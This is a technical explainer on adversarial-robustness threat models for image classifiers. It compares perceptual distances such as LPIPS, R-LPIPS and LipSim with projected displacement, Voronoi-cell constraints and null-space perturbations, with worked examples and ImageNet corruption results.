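| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that when perturbations are about equally visible, their LPIPS distances are similar, even if their pixel norms differ enormously. One moderate LPIPS limit can therefore cover all five attacks, while a pixel-norm limit would have to be very large to do so.

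PAT also helped with common corruptions, which are mostly visible. On ImageNet-100 images, the drop in accuracy caused by corruptions was, on average, 37% as large for the PAT network as for AlexNet, compared with 41% for a network trained on ℓ2 attacks and 55% for one trained normally.

PAT's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the most damaging of four attacks withstood all four on 21.4% of images. A network trained with one version of PAT withstood them on 21.9%, with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images, but its training took only a quarter of the time and used none of the four attacks. Another version of PAT reached 27.8%, with only 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

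Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) withstands unfamiliar attacks fairly well. Its bigger weakness is the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which still fools it on nearly every ImageNet-100 image (last column of the table), even though PAT trains against a version of that attack.

### Similar appearance is not a shared class

People normally give an altered image and the original the same label if they can't tell them apart. A strict enough limit on perceptual distance should therefore permit almost only safe perturbations, but it also excludes many safe ones, such as heavy blur or a sticker in the corner of a photograph. Raising the limit permits these, along with small edits that change the class. ImageNet has many similar dog breeds and bird species, so repainting a few markings could change a bird's true label while altering the picture less than heavy blur does.

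Addepalli and colleagues tested this more directly when they designed their training method for CIFAR-10. They found that LPIPS failed to separate attacks that preserve the label from attacks that change it when computed with a standard AlexNet, but separated them well when computed with an adversarially trained network. This is only modest evidence, since they had no human labels for these attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that the standard AlexNet was the best network for predicting which changes people notice, so the best network for predicting visibility may be a poor choice for predicting a change of class.

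Agreement rates measure how often a perceptual distance matches people's judgements of which of two images is closer to a reference. This is easier than finding one radius that separates label-preserving from label-changing perturbations for every photograph. Even if a distance ranks the changes to each photograph perfectly, a fixed radius can fail because the labels of different photographs may change at different distances.

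### Attacking the distance itself

A neural network computes the perceptual distance, so an attacker can look for small perturbations that distort it. The permitted set can then exclude a safe perturbation because its measured distance is too large, or include a label-changing one because its measured distance is too small.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can easily inflate LPIPS. They searched for perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.05 that changed the network's features as much as possible. Nearly all the perturbed ImageNet-100 validation images had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the originals, which they treat as visible, although they describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. However, 0.05 is about 13/255, and people in Laidlaw's study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks at only 8/255, so some of the large distances may be justified.

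Their alternative, R-LPIPS, applies adversarial training to the distance. At each step, an attack perturbs one of the two distorted patches to make the prediction of the human choice as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the weights to correct it. The figures below average results over the six kinds of distortion that Ghazanfari and colleagues tested, with both distorted patches attacked at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

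| Distance | Agreement with people, no attack | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 58.7% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.5% |

R-LPIPS reduces the loss from about 11 points to 7. For traditional distortions such as noise and blur, which most resemble common corruptions, it makes almost no difference under this attack (63.9% against 63.5%).

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit attacks on classifiers trained with PAT. On CIFAR-10, the stronger PAT network had 9.8% accuracy under LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. They conclude that attacks based on R-LPIPS are stronger. But R-LPIPS gives some perturbations much smaller values than LPIPS does, so the same limit may allow larger changes. They show examples of changes that are hard to see, but a fair comparison would match the two limits by how often people notice the changes.

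*LipSim* (2023) takes a different approach and builds the distance from a network with a mathematical guarantee. The network is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its features f satisfy

‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

for every image and perturbation. If we measure the distance between two images as the ℓ2 distance between their features, an attacker who changes one image by an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 can change that distance by at most 0.1. Suppose one image is 0.5 from the reference and another is 0.8. No attack of norm 0.1 on either image can reverse their order.

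A 1-Lipschitz perceptual distance is hard to manipulate because an edit can change it by at most the edit's ℓ2 norm. The bound also applies to edits that change the true label, so the distance must be small for any such edit with a small norm.

### Sets with no simple shape

The trimming step in PGD, called projection, returns an image to the nearest point in the permitted set. This is easy for the usual norm limits. An ℓ2 attack shrinks the perturbation to the permitted length, and an ℓ∞ attack trims each pixel's change. These sets are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in a set stays inside it.

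The set of images within an LPIPS limit is generally not convex, so finding the nearest image within it is hard. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. One searches along the straight line back to the original image for a point at the limit. The other uses Newton's method, which repeatedly estimates how the distance changes near the current image and moves towards the limit.

The choice had a large effect on measured robustness. With the same PAT network on ImageNet-100 and the same AlexNet limit, accuracy under PPGD was 45.2% with the line search and 28.7% with Newton's method. LPA reduced accuracy to 2.4%. Testing only with PPGD and the line search would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

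Perceptual attacks also take more computation. PPGD has to compute which pixel changes produce a step of a given length in feature space. With five iterations for that calculation and ten for the line search, each step needs at least 19 forward passes through a network, compared with one for ordinary PGD. The attack used in PAT skips projection, so it needs only about twice as many forward passes as PGD. Muthukumar and colleagues designed projected displacement to have convex permitted sets, partly to make projection efficient.

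### Specialised images

People can judge how similar everyday photographs are, but such judgements may not exist for X-rays or microscope images, and collecting them might require experts. Laidlaw and colleagues need no human data because they give all features equal weight. Zhang and colleagues' results support this choice, since fitted weights improved AlexNet's agreement with people by less than a point. PAT can also compute distances with the classifier it is training, so it doesn't need a separate network.

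This removes the need for similarity judgements during training, but the distance still needs to be checked. Laidlaw's human study used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its results may not carry over to a medical scan in which a faint spot changes the diagnosis. Muthukumar and colleagues also object that perceptual threat models depend on pre-trained or fine-tuned networks. An untrained network is a poor substitute, since one with random weights agreed with people 64.3% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests, only about one percentage point more than the ℓ2 norm.

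### Asking a model what the picture shows

A vision-language model, which accepts images and answers in text, can name an altered image's class without computing a distance or setting a threshold. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the original label less often than people did. The results don't show how often GPT-4 and the people agreed on the same image, and newer models may do much better than GPT-4.

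An automated judge could also share the weaknesses of the classifier it is checking. If a perturbation makes both misclassify a frog as a deer, the judge would wrongly record the perturbation as label-changing. Researchers could measure this by comparing the judge's labels with people's on the same attacked images, with separate counts for images that people label as before and images that they label differently.

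## Estimating unsafe directions from training images

Projected displacement (PD), a threat function proposed by Muthukumar and colleagues, needs only labelled training images, not a trained network or similarity judgements. For each image, PD treats the directions towards images of other classes as unsafe. It scores a perturbation by how far the image moves along any of these directions, relative to the distance at which the class should change. Muthukumar and colleagues define an exact version, which requires the true label of every possible image, and a practical version that uses estimates.

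### Scores when the class regions are known

Suppose we know the true label of every image, so we know the region of image space that each class occupies. For an image x and an unsafe direction u, let g\*(x, u) be the distance we can travel from x along u before leaving the region of x's class. A perturbation δ moves the image a distance ⟨δ, u⟩ along u, where ⟨δ, u⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. This number is negative if δ points away from u. The exact score is

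d\*(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g\*(x, u).

A score of 0.5 means that δ covers at most half the distance to the class boundary in every unsafe direction.

In the four-pixel example, perturbation b lowers every pixel by 0.15, straight towards the boundary, and again scores 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Raising every pixel by 0.15 has the same norm but scores 0, because it moves the image away from the boundary. No norm can distinguish these two perturbations, because δ and −δ always have the same norm.

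### Why label-changing perturbations score above 1

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every label-changing perturbation has an exact score above 1. Take a perturbation of length t that changes the true label of x, and let u be its direction. A step of length t along u reaches another class, so u is unsafe. The image leaves its original class region before the end of that step, so g\*(x, u) is less than t. The perturbation lies entirely along u, so u alone gives a score of t/g\*(x, u), which is more than 1. Considering other unsafe directions can raise the score but not lower it.

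The proof assumes that every class region is open, meaning that each image in it has a small ball of images with the same label around it. If x + δ shows a ship, then a slightly shorter step in the same direction also leads to a ship, so the original class ends before x + δ. Openness also keeps g\* above zero, so the formula can divide by it.

However, open regions cannot fill the whole space of possible images, because that space is connected and a connected space cannot be divided into two or more non-empty, non-overlapping open regions. The assumption therefore requires gaps between the classes, made up of images outside the domain of h\*. These might include half-blended photographs that people cannot label.

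The four-pixel example has no gap, because an image with a sum of exactly 2 counts as dark. Lowering every pixel by 0.1 changes the label and scores exactly 1. Without gaps, we would have to set the threshold slightly below 1, and the score would be undefined for an image that is on a boundary.

The theorem removes one conflict between accuracy and robustness. Under exact PD with a threshold of 1, the true labelling function always passes the robustness test, because every permitted perturbation that stays in the domain is safe. If a classifier fails the test at some image x, it must misclassify either x or an altered image that still has x's label. The altered image may not appear in any test set, so perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs would not guarantee perfect robustness.

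### Safe perturbations can score above 1 too

A perturbation that scores at most 1 is guaranteed to be safe, but one that scores above 1 may also be safe.

Consider a plane in which x is at the origin and the class changes at a straight line one unit away. A perturbation (a, b) moves a units parallel to the line and b units towards it. Let u be a direction at an angle θ from the shortest route to the line. Then u = (sin θ, cos θ) and g\* = 1/cos θ, so u contributes

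(a sin θ + b cos θ) cos θ = ½(b + a sin 2θ + b cos 2θ).

The largest possible value of a sin 2θ + b cos 2θ is √(a² + b²), so the exact score is

(b + √(a² + b²)) / 2.

| Step (a, b) | Exact score | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | No |
| (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | No |
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | No |
| (3, −4) | 0.5 | No |

The sideways step of 3 gets no closer to the line, but it scores 1.5, more than the step that crosses the line. The sideways step scores higher because it also makes progress along diagonal directions that eventually cross the line.

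The same thing happens with perturbation a in the four-pixel example, which points in a safe direction. For a flat boundary at distance D, the formula becomes (b + ‖δ‖₂)/(2D), where b is again the movement towards the boundary. Perturbation a moves 0.05 towards the boundary and has length 0.5, so it scores (0.05 + 0.5)/0.4 = 1.375. Dividing its length by the distance to the boundary in its own direction, as suggested earlier, gives 0.

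This could exclude ordinary noise on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation p of norm 19. Let n be random noise of the same norm. Adding both p and n to the goldfinch gives a slightly noisy pineapple, so p + n points in an unsafe direction. Its length is √(19² + 19²), or about 26.9, since random noise is nearly perpendicular to p. Adding only the noise 3n to the original goldfinch moves the image 40.3 along the direction of p + n. The class changes after at most 26.9 in that direction, so the exact score of 3n is at least 40.3/26.9, or about 1.5. Noise of this strength changes each value by about 0.15 on average, and people would probably still see a goldfinch.

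The proof needed only the perturbation's own direction, so the guarantee would hold without the other directions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the published version of the paper by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, includes them to avoid underestimating a perturbation that partly follows an unsafe direction. The practical version needs them because its list of directions is limited and a new perturbation will almost never point exactly along one of them.

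### Replacing class regions with training images

Every training image of another class supplies one unsafe direction. If x̃ has a different label from x, then the direction from x to x̃ is

u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

The practical version uses only k images from each class, selected by greedy k-centre. This method starts with a random image from the class, then repeatedly adds the image least similar to its nearest already chosen neighbour. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images, treated as vectors of pixel values. If a class contains four two-pixel images at angles of 0°, 10°, 50° and 90°, and the first choice is the one at 0°, the next is the one at 90°. The image at 50° follows, because it is 40° from its nearest chosen neighbour, while the image at 10° is only 10° from its own.

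This spreads the chosen images across the variety within the class. The cosine does not depend on overall brightness, so a photograph and a uniformly darker copy count as identical. The method also tends to pick unusual images, which may include noisy or wrongly labelled ones, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' digit program excluded the least typical images.

The distance to the class boundary is also unknown. The label must change somewhere between x and x̃, so the boundary is no further away than x̃. The practical version estimates this distance as β‖x̃ − x‖₂, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The score is then

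d(x, δ) = the largest value, over the chosen images x̃ of other classes, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂).

Muthukumar and colleagues use k = 50 and β = 1/2 by default. For an ImageNet photograph, this gives 50 × 999 = 49,950 unsafe directions.

Suppose x is at the origin of a plane and the chosen images of other classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 2). With β = 1/2, the estimated boundaries are 2 units from x toward the first image and 1 unit from x toward the second.

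| Perturbation | Score towards (4, 0) | Score towards (0, 2) | PD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/1 = 3 | 3 |
| (−3, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same perturbation can score differently at another image. An image of x's class at (2, 0) is 2 units from the chosen image at (4, 0), so the estimated boundary is 1 unit away and the perturbation (1, 0) scores 1 instead of 0.5.

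### Errors from missing directions

The perturbation (−3, −3) scores 0 whatever the altered image shows. If a ship photograph lies at that point but was not among the chosen images, the score is still 0 even though the label has changed. Missing directions can therefore make an unsafe perturbation look safe, an error that the exact version rules out. Two test photographs of different classes could even score below 1 when measured from each other, and a robust classifier would then have to mislabel one of them.

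Choosing more images adds directions, which can raise scores but never lower them. However, small edits to a photograph are hard to cover this way, because a training set rarely contains two photographs that differ only in one object.

A perturbation cannot move further along any direction than its own length, so its score is at most its ℓ2 norm divided by the smallest estimated boundary distance. The pineapple edit has a norm of 19. If the nearest chosen image of another class is 130 away, Gaziv and colleagues' figure for a typical pair of photographs, the estimated boundary is half that distance, 65, and the edit scores at most 19/65, or 0.29. It could score above 1 only if a chosen image of another class were less than 38 from the goldfinch photograph.

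The practical version allows the strong noise that the exact version excludes. Random noise of norm 57 is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so even the largest of its 49,950 scores would be only about 0.01 if the chosen images were 130 away and the noise pushed no pixel beyond its valid range. The exact score was at least 1.5 because it included the direction towards a pineapple with the same noise. The practical version leaves out that direction because the noisy pineapple is not a training image.

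The practical score therefore differs from the exact one in more than precision. Leaving out most unsafe directions lets through strong noise, as intended, but also small object replacements. A much lower threshold might still separate the noise from the pineapple, but it would no longer correspond to the estimated class boundary.

The method also compares pixels at fixed positions, so a training photograph of a pineapple in the centre is little help in identifying the addition of a pineapple in a corner as unsafe. Fixing this would require many shifted and resized copies of each training image, much like those Tramèr and colleagues made for digits.

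### Errors from the estimated boundary

Moving in a straight line from one photograph to another fades out the first while fading in the second, and at the midpoint both are at half strength. Setting β = 1/2 assumes that the true label changes there.

If the label changes a quarter of the way from x to the image at (4, 0), the perturbation (1.5, 0) is unsafe but scores only 0.75. If it changes three quarters of the way along, (2.5, 0) is safe but scores 1.25. No single value of β is right for every pair of photographs, because a picture's contrast or the size of its main object may make it dominate a blend.

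Setting β = 1 would put the estimated boundary at the other image. An almost complete cross-fade to a ship would score just under 1, although people would already see a ship. Halfway (β = 0.5) is also the only choice that puts the boundary in the same place whichever image we measure from. With β = 0.3, the boundary would be 30% of the way from the goldfinch to the ship if we measured from the goldfinch, but 70% of the way if we measured from the ship.

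Changing β multiplies every score by the same factor, so it cannot correct the relative distances in different directions. For example, all scores are twice as high with β = 1/4 as with β = 1/2, so doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 permits the same perturbations as before.

Muthukumar and colleagues do not expect the score to rank two safe perturbations by how visible they are, or to detect images that fall outside the domain. A low score is therefore not evidence that people can still recognise the picture.

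### Returning a perturbation to the permitted set

Each unsafe direction imposes one limit on a perturbation,

⟨δ, u⟩ ≤ ε · g(x, u),

where g is the estimated boundary distance and ε is the threshold. The perturbations that satisfy one such limit lie on one side of a flat surface, in what is called a half-space. The permitted set is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it is convex. In the worked example with ε = 1, it contains every perturbation with a first coordinate of at most 2 and a second coordinate of at most 1. It extends without end in the other directions, although valid pixel values limit how far an actual image can move.

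A convex threat function makes attacks easier to run, but the set of safe perturbations need not be convex. If the function permits two perturbations, it must also permit their average, even if the averaged picture shows something else.

For a single limit, PGD's projection step replaces δ with

δ − max(⟨δ, u⟩ − ε · g(x, u), 0) · u.

This removes just enough movement along u to satisfy the limit. When there are many limits, Muthukumar and colleagues use a greedy procedure that repeatedly applies the largest correction any limit requires.

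The perturbation (3, 3), which scores 3 in the worked example, exceeds the limit on its second coordinate by 2 and on its first by 1. The procedure moves it to (3, 1), then to (2, 1), the nearest permitted point. It finds the nearest point here because the two directions are perpendicular. When directions meet at other angles, successive corrections can end at a permitted point that is not the nearest one, and stopping too soon can leave some limits exceeded. Finding the exact nearest point requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits.

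A quicker method is to multiply δ by ε/d(x, δ). Doubling a perturbation doubles its score, so this scaling brings any perturbation above the threshold exactly onto the edge of the set. It turns (3, 3) into (1, 1), which is 2.83 from the original perturbation, while (2, 1) is only 2.24 away. Scaling weakens the perturbation in every direction, even where no limit requires it, so an attack that uses it may miss damaging perturbations and make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

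### Computing cost and tracing a score

For ImageNet, the method stores 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. Each image has 150,528 numbers, so the 50,000 images contain about 7.5 billion. They take up about 30 gigabytes at four bytes per number, or 7.5 gigabytes at one byte per number, as in ordinary image files. Scoring one perturbation takes roughly 7.5 billion multiplications, and an attack that projects after each step repeats them every time.

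Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the same calculation can be written as a one-layer neural network with 7.5 billion parameters. Its parameters are the stored images, so it needs no training, unlike the networks behind perceptual distances. The only preparation is choosing those images once for the whole dataset. The method could therefore suit specialised images such as X-rays, if there are enough labelled examples.

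Every positive score also comes from a particular training image, the one whose direction gave the largest value. In the worked example, the score of the direction (1, 0) comes from the image at (4, 0). A researcher can look up that image to see which change of class the score reflects, which helps to find labelling errors. If someone labelled a goldfinch photograph "ship", the method would treat the direction towards it as unsafe for other goldfinches. Because the score is a maximum, one mislabelled image can raise it.

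### A nearest-neighbour rule in another form

Tramèr and colleagues' lemma suggests that exact PD is about as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. We can show this directly, even though exact PD sometimes gives safe perturbations high scores. If we start from a labelled image and move in small steps that each score at most 1, no step can change the true label. If a class region is open and connected, a chain of such steps can reach every image in it. Someone with exact PD and one labelled image from each connected piece of each class region could therefore label every image in the domain.

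Practical PD avoids this circularity because it needs only labelled training images, but it replaces the perfect classifier with a much weaker one. With β = 1/2, an altered image satisfies the limit for x̃ at threshold 1 exactly when it is at least as close to x as to x̃. To see this, write v = x̃ − x. The condition ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ − v‖₂² simplifies to

⟨δ, v⟩ ≤ ½‖v‖₂²,

and dividing both sides by ½‖v‖₂² gives a score of at most 1. The permitted set therefore contains every perturbation that leaves the image at least as close to x as to any chosen image of another class. Apart from ties, this is the region V_x that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri defined, with the ℓ2 norm as the distance and the chosen images in place of all possible data.

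A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the chosen images therefore has perfect robust accuracy on them at any threshold below 1. If x is one of these images, any permitted alteration of x is closer to x than to any chosen image of another class, so its nearest neighbour has the right label. This classifier would do badly on new photographs, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

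Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, found the same connection for a similar threat model. They limit the norm of each perturbation and require the perturbed image to stay inside the *Voronoi cell* of x, which contains every point closer to x than to any other image in the dataset. These cells never overlap, so the norm limit can grow without forcing a classifier to mislabel another image in the dataset. Kim and colleagues prove that, as the limit grows, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the most robust on the training data, and that only classifiers matching it everywhere except on the cell boundaries are equally robust.

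They see it as an advantage that the method needs no reference classifier. Using an estimate of the Bayes optimal classifier could also prevent the conflict with accuracy, but robustness would then depend on the estimate chosen. Yet their theorem means that, at large limits, robustness under their threat model measures agreement with a nearest-neighbour rule. That rule then serves as the reference, and it depends on the choice of dataset and distance.

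### Training with these regions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) had already used Voronoi cells as permitted sets for adversarial training in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. They argue that balls around training images leave most of the space near realistic images uncovered. If realistic images form a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off it, and small balls around scattered points on the surface cover little of its surroundings. Voronoi cells extend much further from the surface.

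For each training image, the method uses only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes. These are the images most likely to limit the cell, whereas PD uses the same 50 images per class for every photograph and may miss closer ones. However, the method has to search the whole training set for each image's neighbours.

In an artificial task, the two classes were parallel planes in a higher-dimensional space. With 500 extra dimensions, average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes was 0.92 for training with cells and 0.87 for training with balls. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, a network trained with cells was 76.3% accurate, compared with 2.6% for one trained with balls of radius 0.3. Both tests relied on early gradient attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had the same average accuracy over perturbation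 sizes, but training with cells gave lower accuracy on unaltered images and more robustness to large perturbations.

The MNIST result looks less favourable when compared with Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with people. Their participants saw a new digit in 88% of the images edited by hand within the same limit of 0.4. If both percentages applied to the same digits, the network trained with cells would make an invariance error on at least 64% of them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell count the network's stability at 0.4 as an improvement, but much of that stability may consist of keeping the old label when people see a new digit.

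PD could have the same problem if researchers used it for training, but the MNIST result does not directly apply to PD because that experiment used cells based on the ℓ∞ norm. Muthukumar and colleagues invite others to develop training methods and stronger attacks for PD, but neither seems to have appeared yet.

### Directions that a network ignores

A safe direction is different from one that leaves a particular network's output unchanged. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, studies perturbations that have no effect on a network's output at any size. It calls them "harmless", but the term describes only their effect on the network, not on what people see.

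If a network's first layer is linear and has fewer outputs than inputs, some perturbations of the input leave the network's output unchanged. Suppose the layer adds two pixel values together and passes on only the sum. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so the later layers receive the same input as before. These perturbations form the layer's null space, which has n − m dimensions for a layer with n inputs and m independent outputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a first layer with 1,000 independent outputs has a null space of 2,072 dimensions.

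Chen and colleagues enlarged such perturbations 32-fold on CIFAR-10, and the network's outputs changed only by rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁵. They also used the perturbations to make pictures unrecognisable to people without reducing classification accuracy. This resembles Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment with ignored values, except that linear algebra gives these perturbations exactly. Perturbations designed for one network usually changed another network's output, so Chen and colleagues propose using them as fingerprints to identify models.

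We therefore cannot tell from the network's stability under these perturbations whether the true label has changed. If a perturbation in the null space turned a frog into a deer, the network would necessarily make an invariance error.

Practical PD has its own null space. On ImageNet, it uses 49,950 directions in a 150,528-dimensional space, which leaves at least 100,578 dimensions where perturbations of any size score exactly 0. Many of these perturbations may be meaningless noise, since 50,000 photographs probably cover most broad patterns in natural images. But an attacker could search the null space for fine details that make people see another class, and PD would permit any that keep pixel values valid.

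## Scoring corruptions and class swaps on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet by comparing common corruptions, which they treat as safe, with *class swaps*, which replace a photograph with one from another class. On average, noise, blur, compression and occlusion scored well below the swaps, but severe weather effects and digital changes such as brightness scored about as high.

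### How the test works

A class swap uses two validation photographs, x and x̃, with different labels. The perturbation is δ = x̃ − x, so the altered image x + δ is x̃. If both labels are correct, the perturbation must be unsafe, so nobody has to judge the altered image. PD takes its directions from training photographs, so x̃ is not one of the images it stores.

The corruptions come from ImageNet-C and from ImageNet-C̄, a later collection with different styles. Muthukumar and colleagues count 30 styles at five severity levels, or 150 corruptions, although their list names only 28 styles. They applied each corruption to 5,000 randomly chosen validation photographs and averaged the scores.

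They scored the perturbations with four threat functions: PD, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned on human judgements of whole images.

### One lionfish, 49 corruptions

Muthukumar and colleagues also give the individual scores for one photograph of a lionfish. The table shows the class swap and some of the 49 corruptions, all at severity 5. Each measure has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column. The ℓ2 scores are norms multiplied by a constant.

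| Change to the lionfish | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 (rescaled) | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class swap | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.22 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Frost | 0.58 | 0.34 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
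| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

The ℓ∞ norm barely distinguishes the swap from Gaussian noise, and it scores speckle noise slightly above the swap (0.91), because strong noise nearly always changes some value by almost the full range. PD does much better. Its score for Gaussian noise is 15% of its score for the swap, compared with 70% for the ℓ2 norm and 56% for DreamSim.

The swap scores higher than all 49 corruptions under PD, DreamSim and even the ℓ2 norm, though its ℓ2 margin over snow is tiny. For this photograph, any PD threshold between 2.53 and 3.30 would permit all the corruptions and exclude the swap. But the same threshold has to work for every photograph, and Muthukumar and colleagues use a much lower one.

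### Thresholds and quadrants

Muthukumar and colleagues call a score high if it exceeds 1 for PD, 0.5 for ℓ∞ or 0.25 for DreamSim. They set each threshold at roughly half the average score of the class swaps, and acknowledge that a single cut-off is coarse.

At these thresholds, 36 of the 49 lionfish corruptions score high on ℓ∞, 16 on DreamSim and 8 on PD. (Two more have a DreamSim score that rounds to exactly 0.25.)

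For the main test, Muthukumar and colleagues plot each corruption's average PD score against its average ℓ∞ score, and then against its average DreamSim score. The thresholds divide each plot into four quadrants.

| | Other measure low | Other measure high |
|---|---|---|
| **PD high** | Quadrant III: some corruptions that ℓ∞ scores low | Quadrant II: severe weather and digital corruptions |
| **PD low** | Quadrant IV: almost all corruptions at severity 1 | Quadrant I: many kinds of noise and blur |

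Quadrant I is the best evidence for PD. Muthukumar and colleagues judged from examples they looked at themselves that people can still make out the object in these pictures, even at high severity. Some blur, noise and occlusion corruptions have a high ℓ∞ norm even at severity 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 would exclude some of the mildest corruptions in the test.

Corruptions in quadrants II and III exceed the PD threshold. If they are all safe, which is an assumption of the test, PD misclassifies them all.

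### Weather and digital changes

The average PD scores by category show where these errors occur. The last column gives the average DreamSim score at severity 5.

| Category | PD, severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | DreamSim, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Noise | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
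| Blur | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Digital | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 0.32 |
| Weather | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.91 | 2.30 | 0.46 |

Weather corruptions (fog, frost and snow) average 1.53 at severity 2, above the threshold of 1. Digital corruptions, which include brightness, contrast, saturation and elastic distortion, pass the threshold at severity 3. The other four categories stay below it at every severity.

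Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. Weather corruptions at severity 5 score 2.30 on average, while class swaps average only about 2, so a threshold high enough to permit the average weather corruption at that severity would also permit the average class swap.

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that PD can exclude unsafe perturbations while permitting most of the common corruptions. Of the 28 styles they list, 21 belong to the four low-scoring categories, so "most" is fair by number of styles. But that proportion depends on how many kinds of noise and blur the two collections contain. For a camera on a car, fog and changing light may matter more than all nine styles of noise.

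### Why fog resembles a different photograph

With the default β = 1/2, the PD score of a perturbation δ towards a training photograph x̃ is

2⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ / ‖x̃ − x‖₂².

Consider a uniform increase in brightness, which adds the same amount c to every value. If m and m̃ are the average values of x and x̃, and D is the mean squared difference between the two photographs, the score becomes

2c(m̃ − m) / D.

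For example, take a dark photograph with an average of 0.4 and a bright one with an average of 0.7, and let D be 0.15. Brightening the dark photograph by 0.3 scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.15 = 1.2, which exceeds the threshold even though the object in the picture has not changed. The score is high because the two photographs differ partly in brightness.

Loss of contrast works in a similar way. The difference x̃ − x adds one photograph and takes the other away, so anything that fades the original makes progress along it. Suppose x and x̃ have the same average brightness but unrelated patterns of light and dark, with squared lengths V and Ṽ. Fading x by a share a towards flat grey scores

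2aV / (V + Ṽ).

If both photographs have equal contrast, the score is a, so it cannot exceed 1. But if x̃ has only a quarter of the squared pattern length, the score is 1.6a, and fading by 80% gives 1.28. PD takes the highest score over 49,950 training photographs, which probably include some pale, flat ones. Fog fades and brightens the original, so the two effects can add up.

The lionfish scores fit this explanation. Dividing a PD score by the ℓ2 score for the same change removes the effect of size and leaves only that of direction. With the class swap scaled to 1, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression score about 0.2, defocus blur 0.6, brightness 0.7, snow and frost 0.8, fog 1.0 and contrast 1.2. Relative to its size, the loss of contrast is therefore scored as more dangerous than replacing the lionfish with another class.

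This comparison also shows that blur has a low PD score largely because its ℓ2 norm is small. Relative to its ℓ2 norm, blur scores nearly three times as high as noise. On this photograph, an ℓ2 limit would separate blur from the swap without using unsafe directions. PD improves on the ℓ2 norm mainly for noise.

Even the noise score of 0.51 is far higher than independent random changes should produce, since those are nearly perpendicular to every stored direction. This is probably due to clipping, which prevents noise from making black pixels darker or white pixels brighter. On average, the noise therefore lightens dark areas and darkens light ones, which reduces contrast.

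### A missing control

The same formula gives a reason to doubt the high scores for class swaps. Suppose we replace x with a third photograph that has the same average brightness but a pattern unrelated to those of x and x̃. The new pattern contributes nothing to the score towards x̃, so the score comes only from removing x. It is 2V / (V + Ṽ), the same as for replacing x with flat grey.

Many real photographs share features, such as a bright sky at the top or an object in the middle, so a swapped-in photograph can score higher if it resembles a stored image. The simplified calculation does not show how much of an actual swap's score comes from this resemblance.

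The lionfish swap scored 3.30, which is possible only if the perturbation is at least 1.65 times as long as the distance from the lionfish to the training photograph that produced the score. That photograph must therefore be much closer to the lionfish than the swapped-in picture is, so PD's score did not simply come from a near-copy of the new picture.

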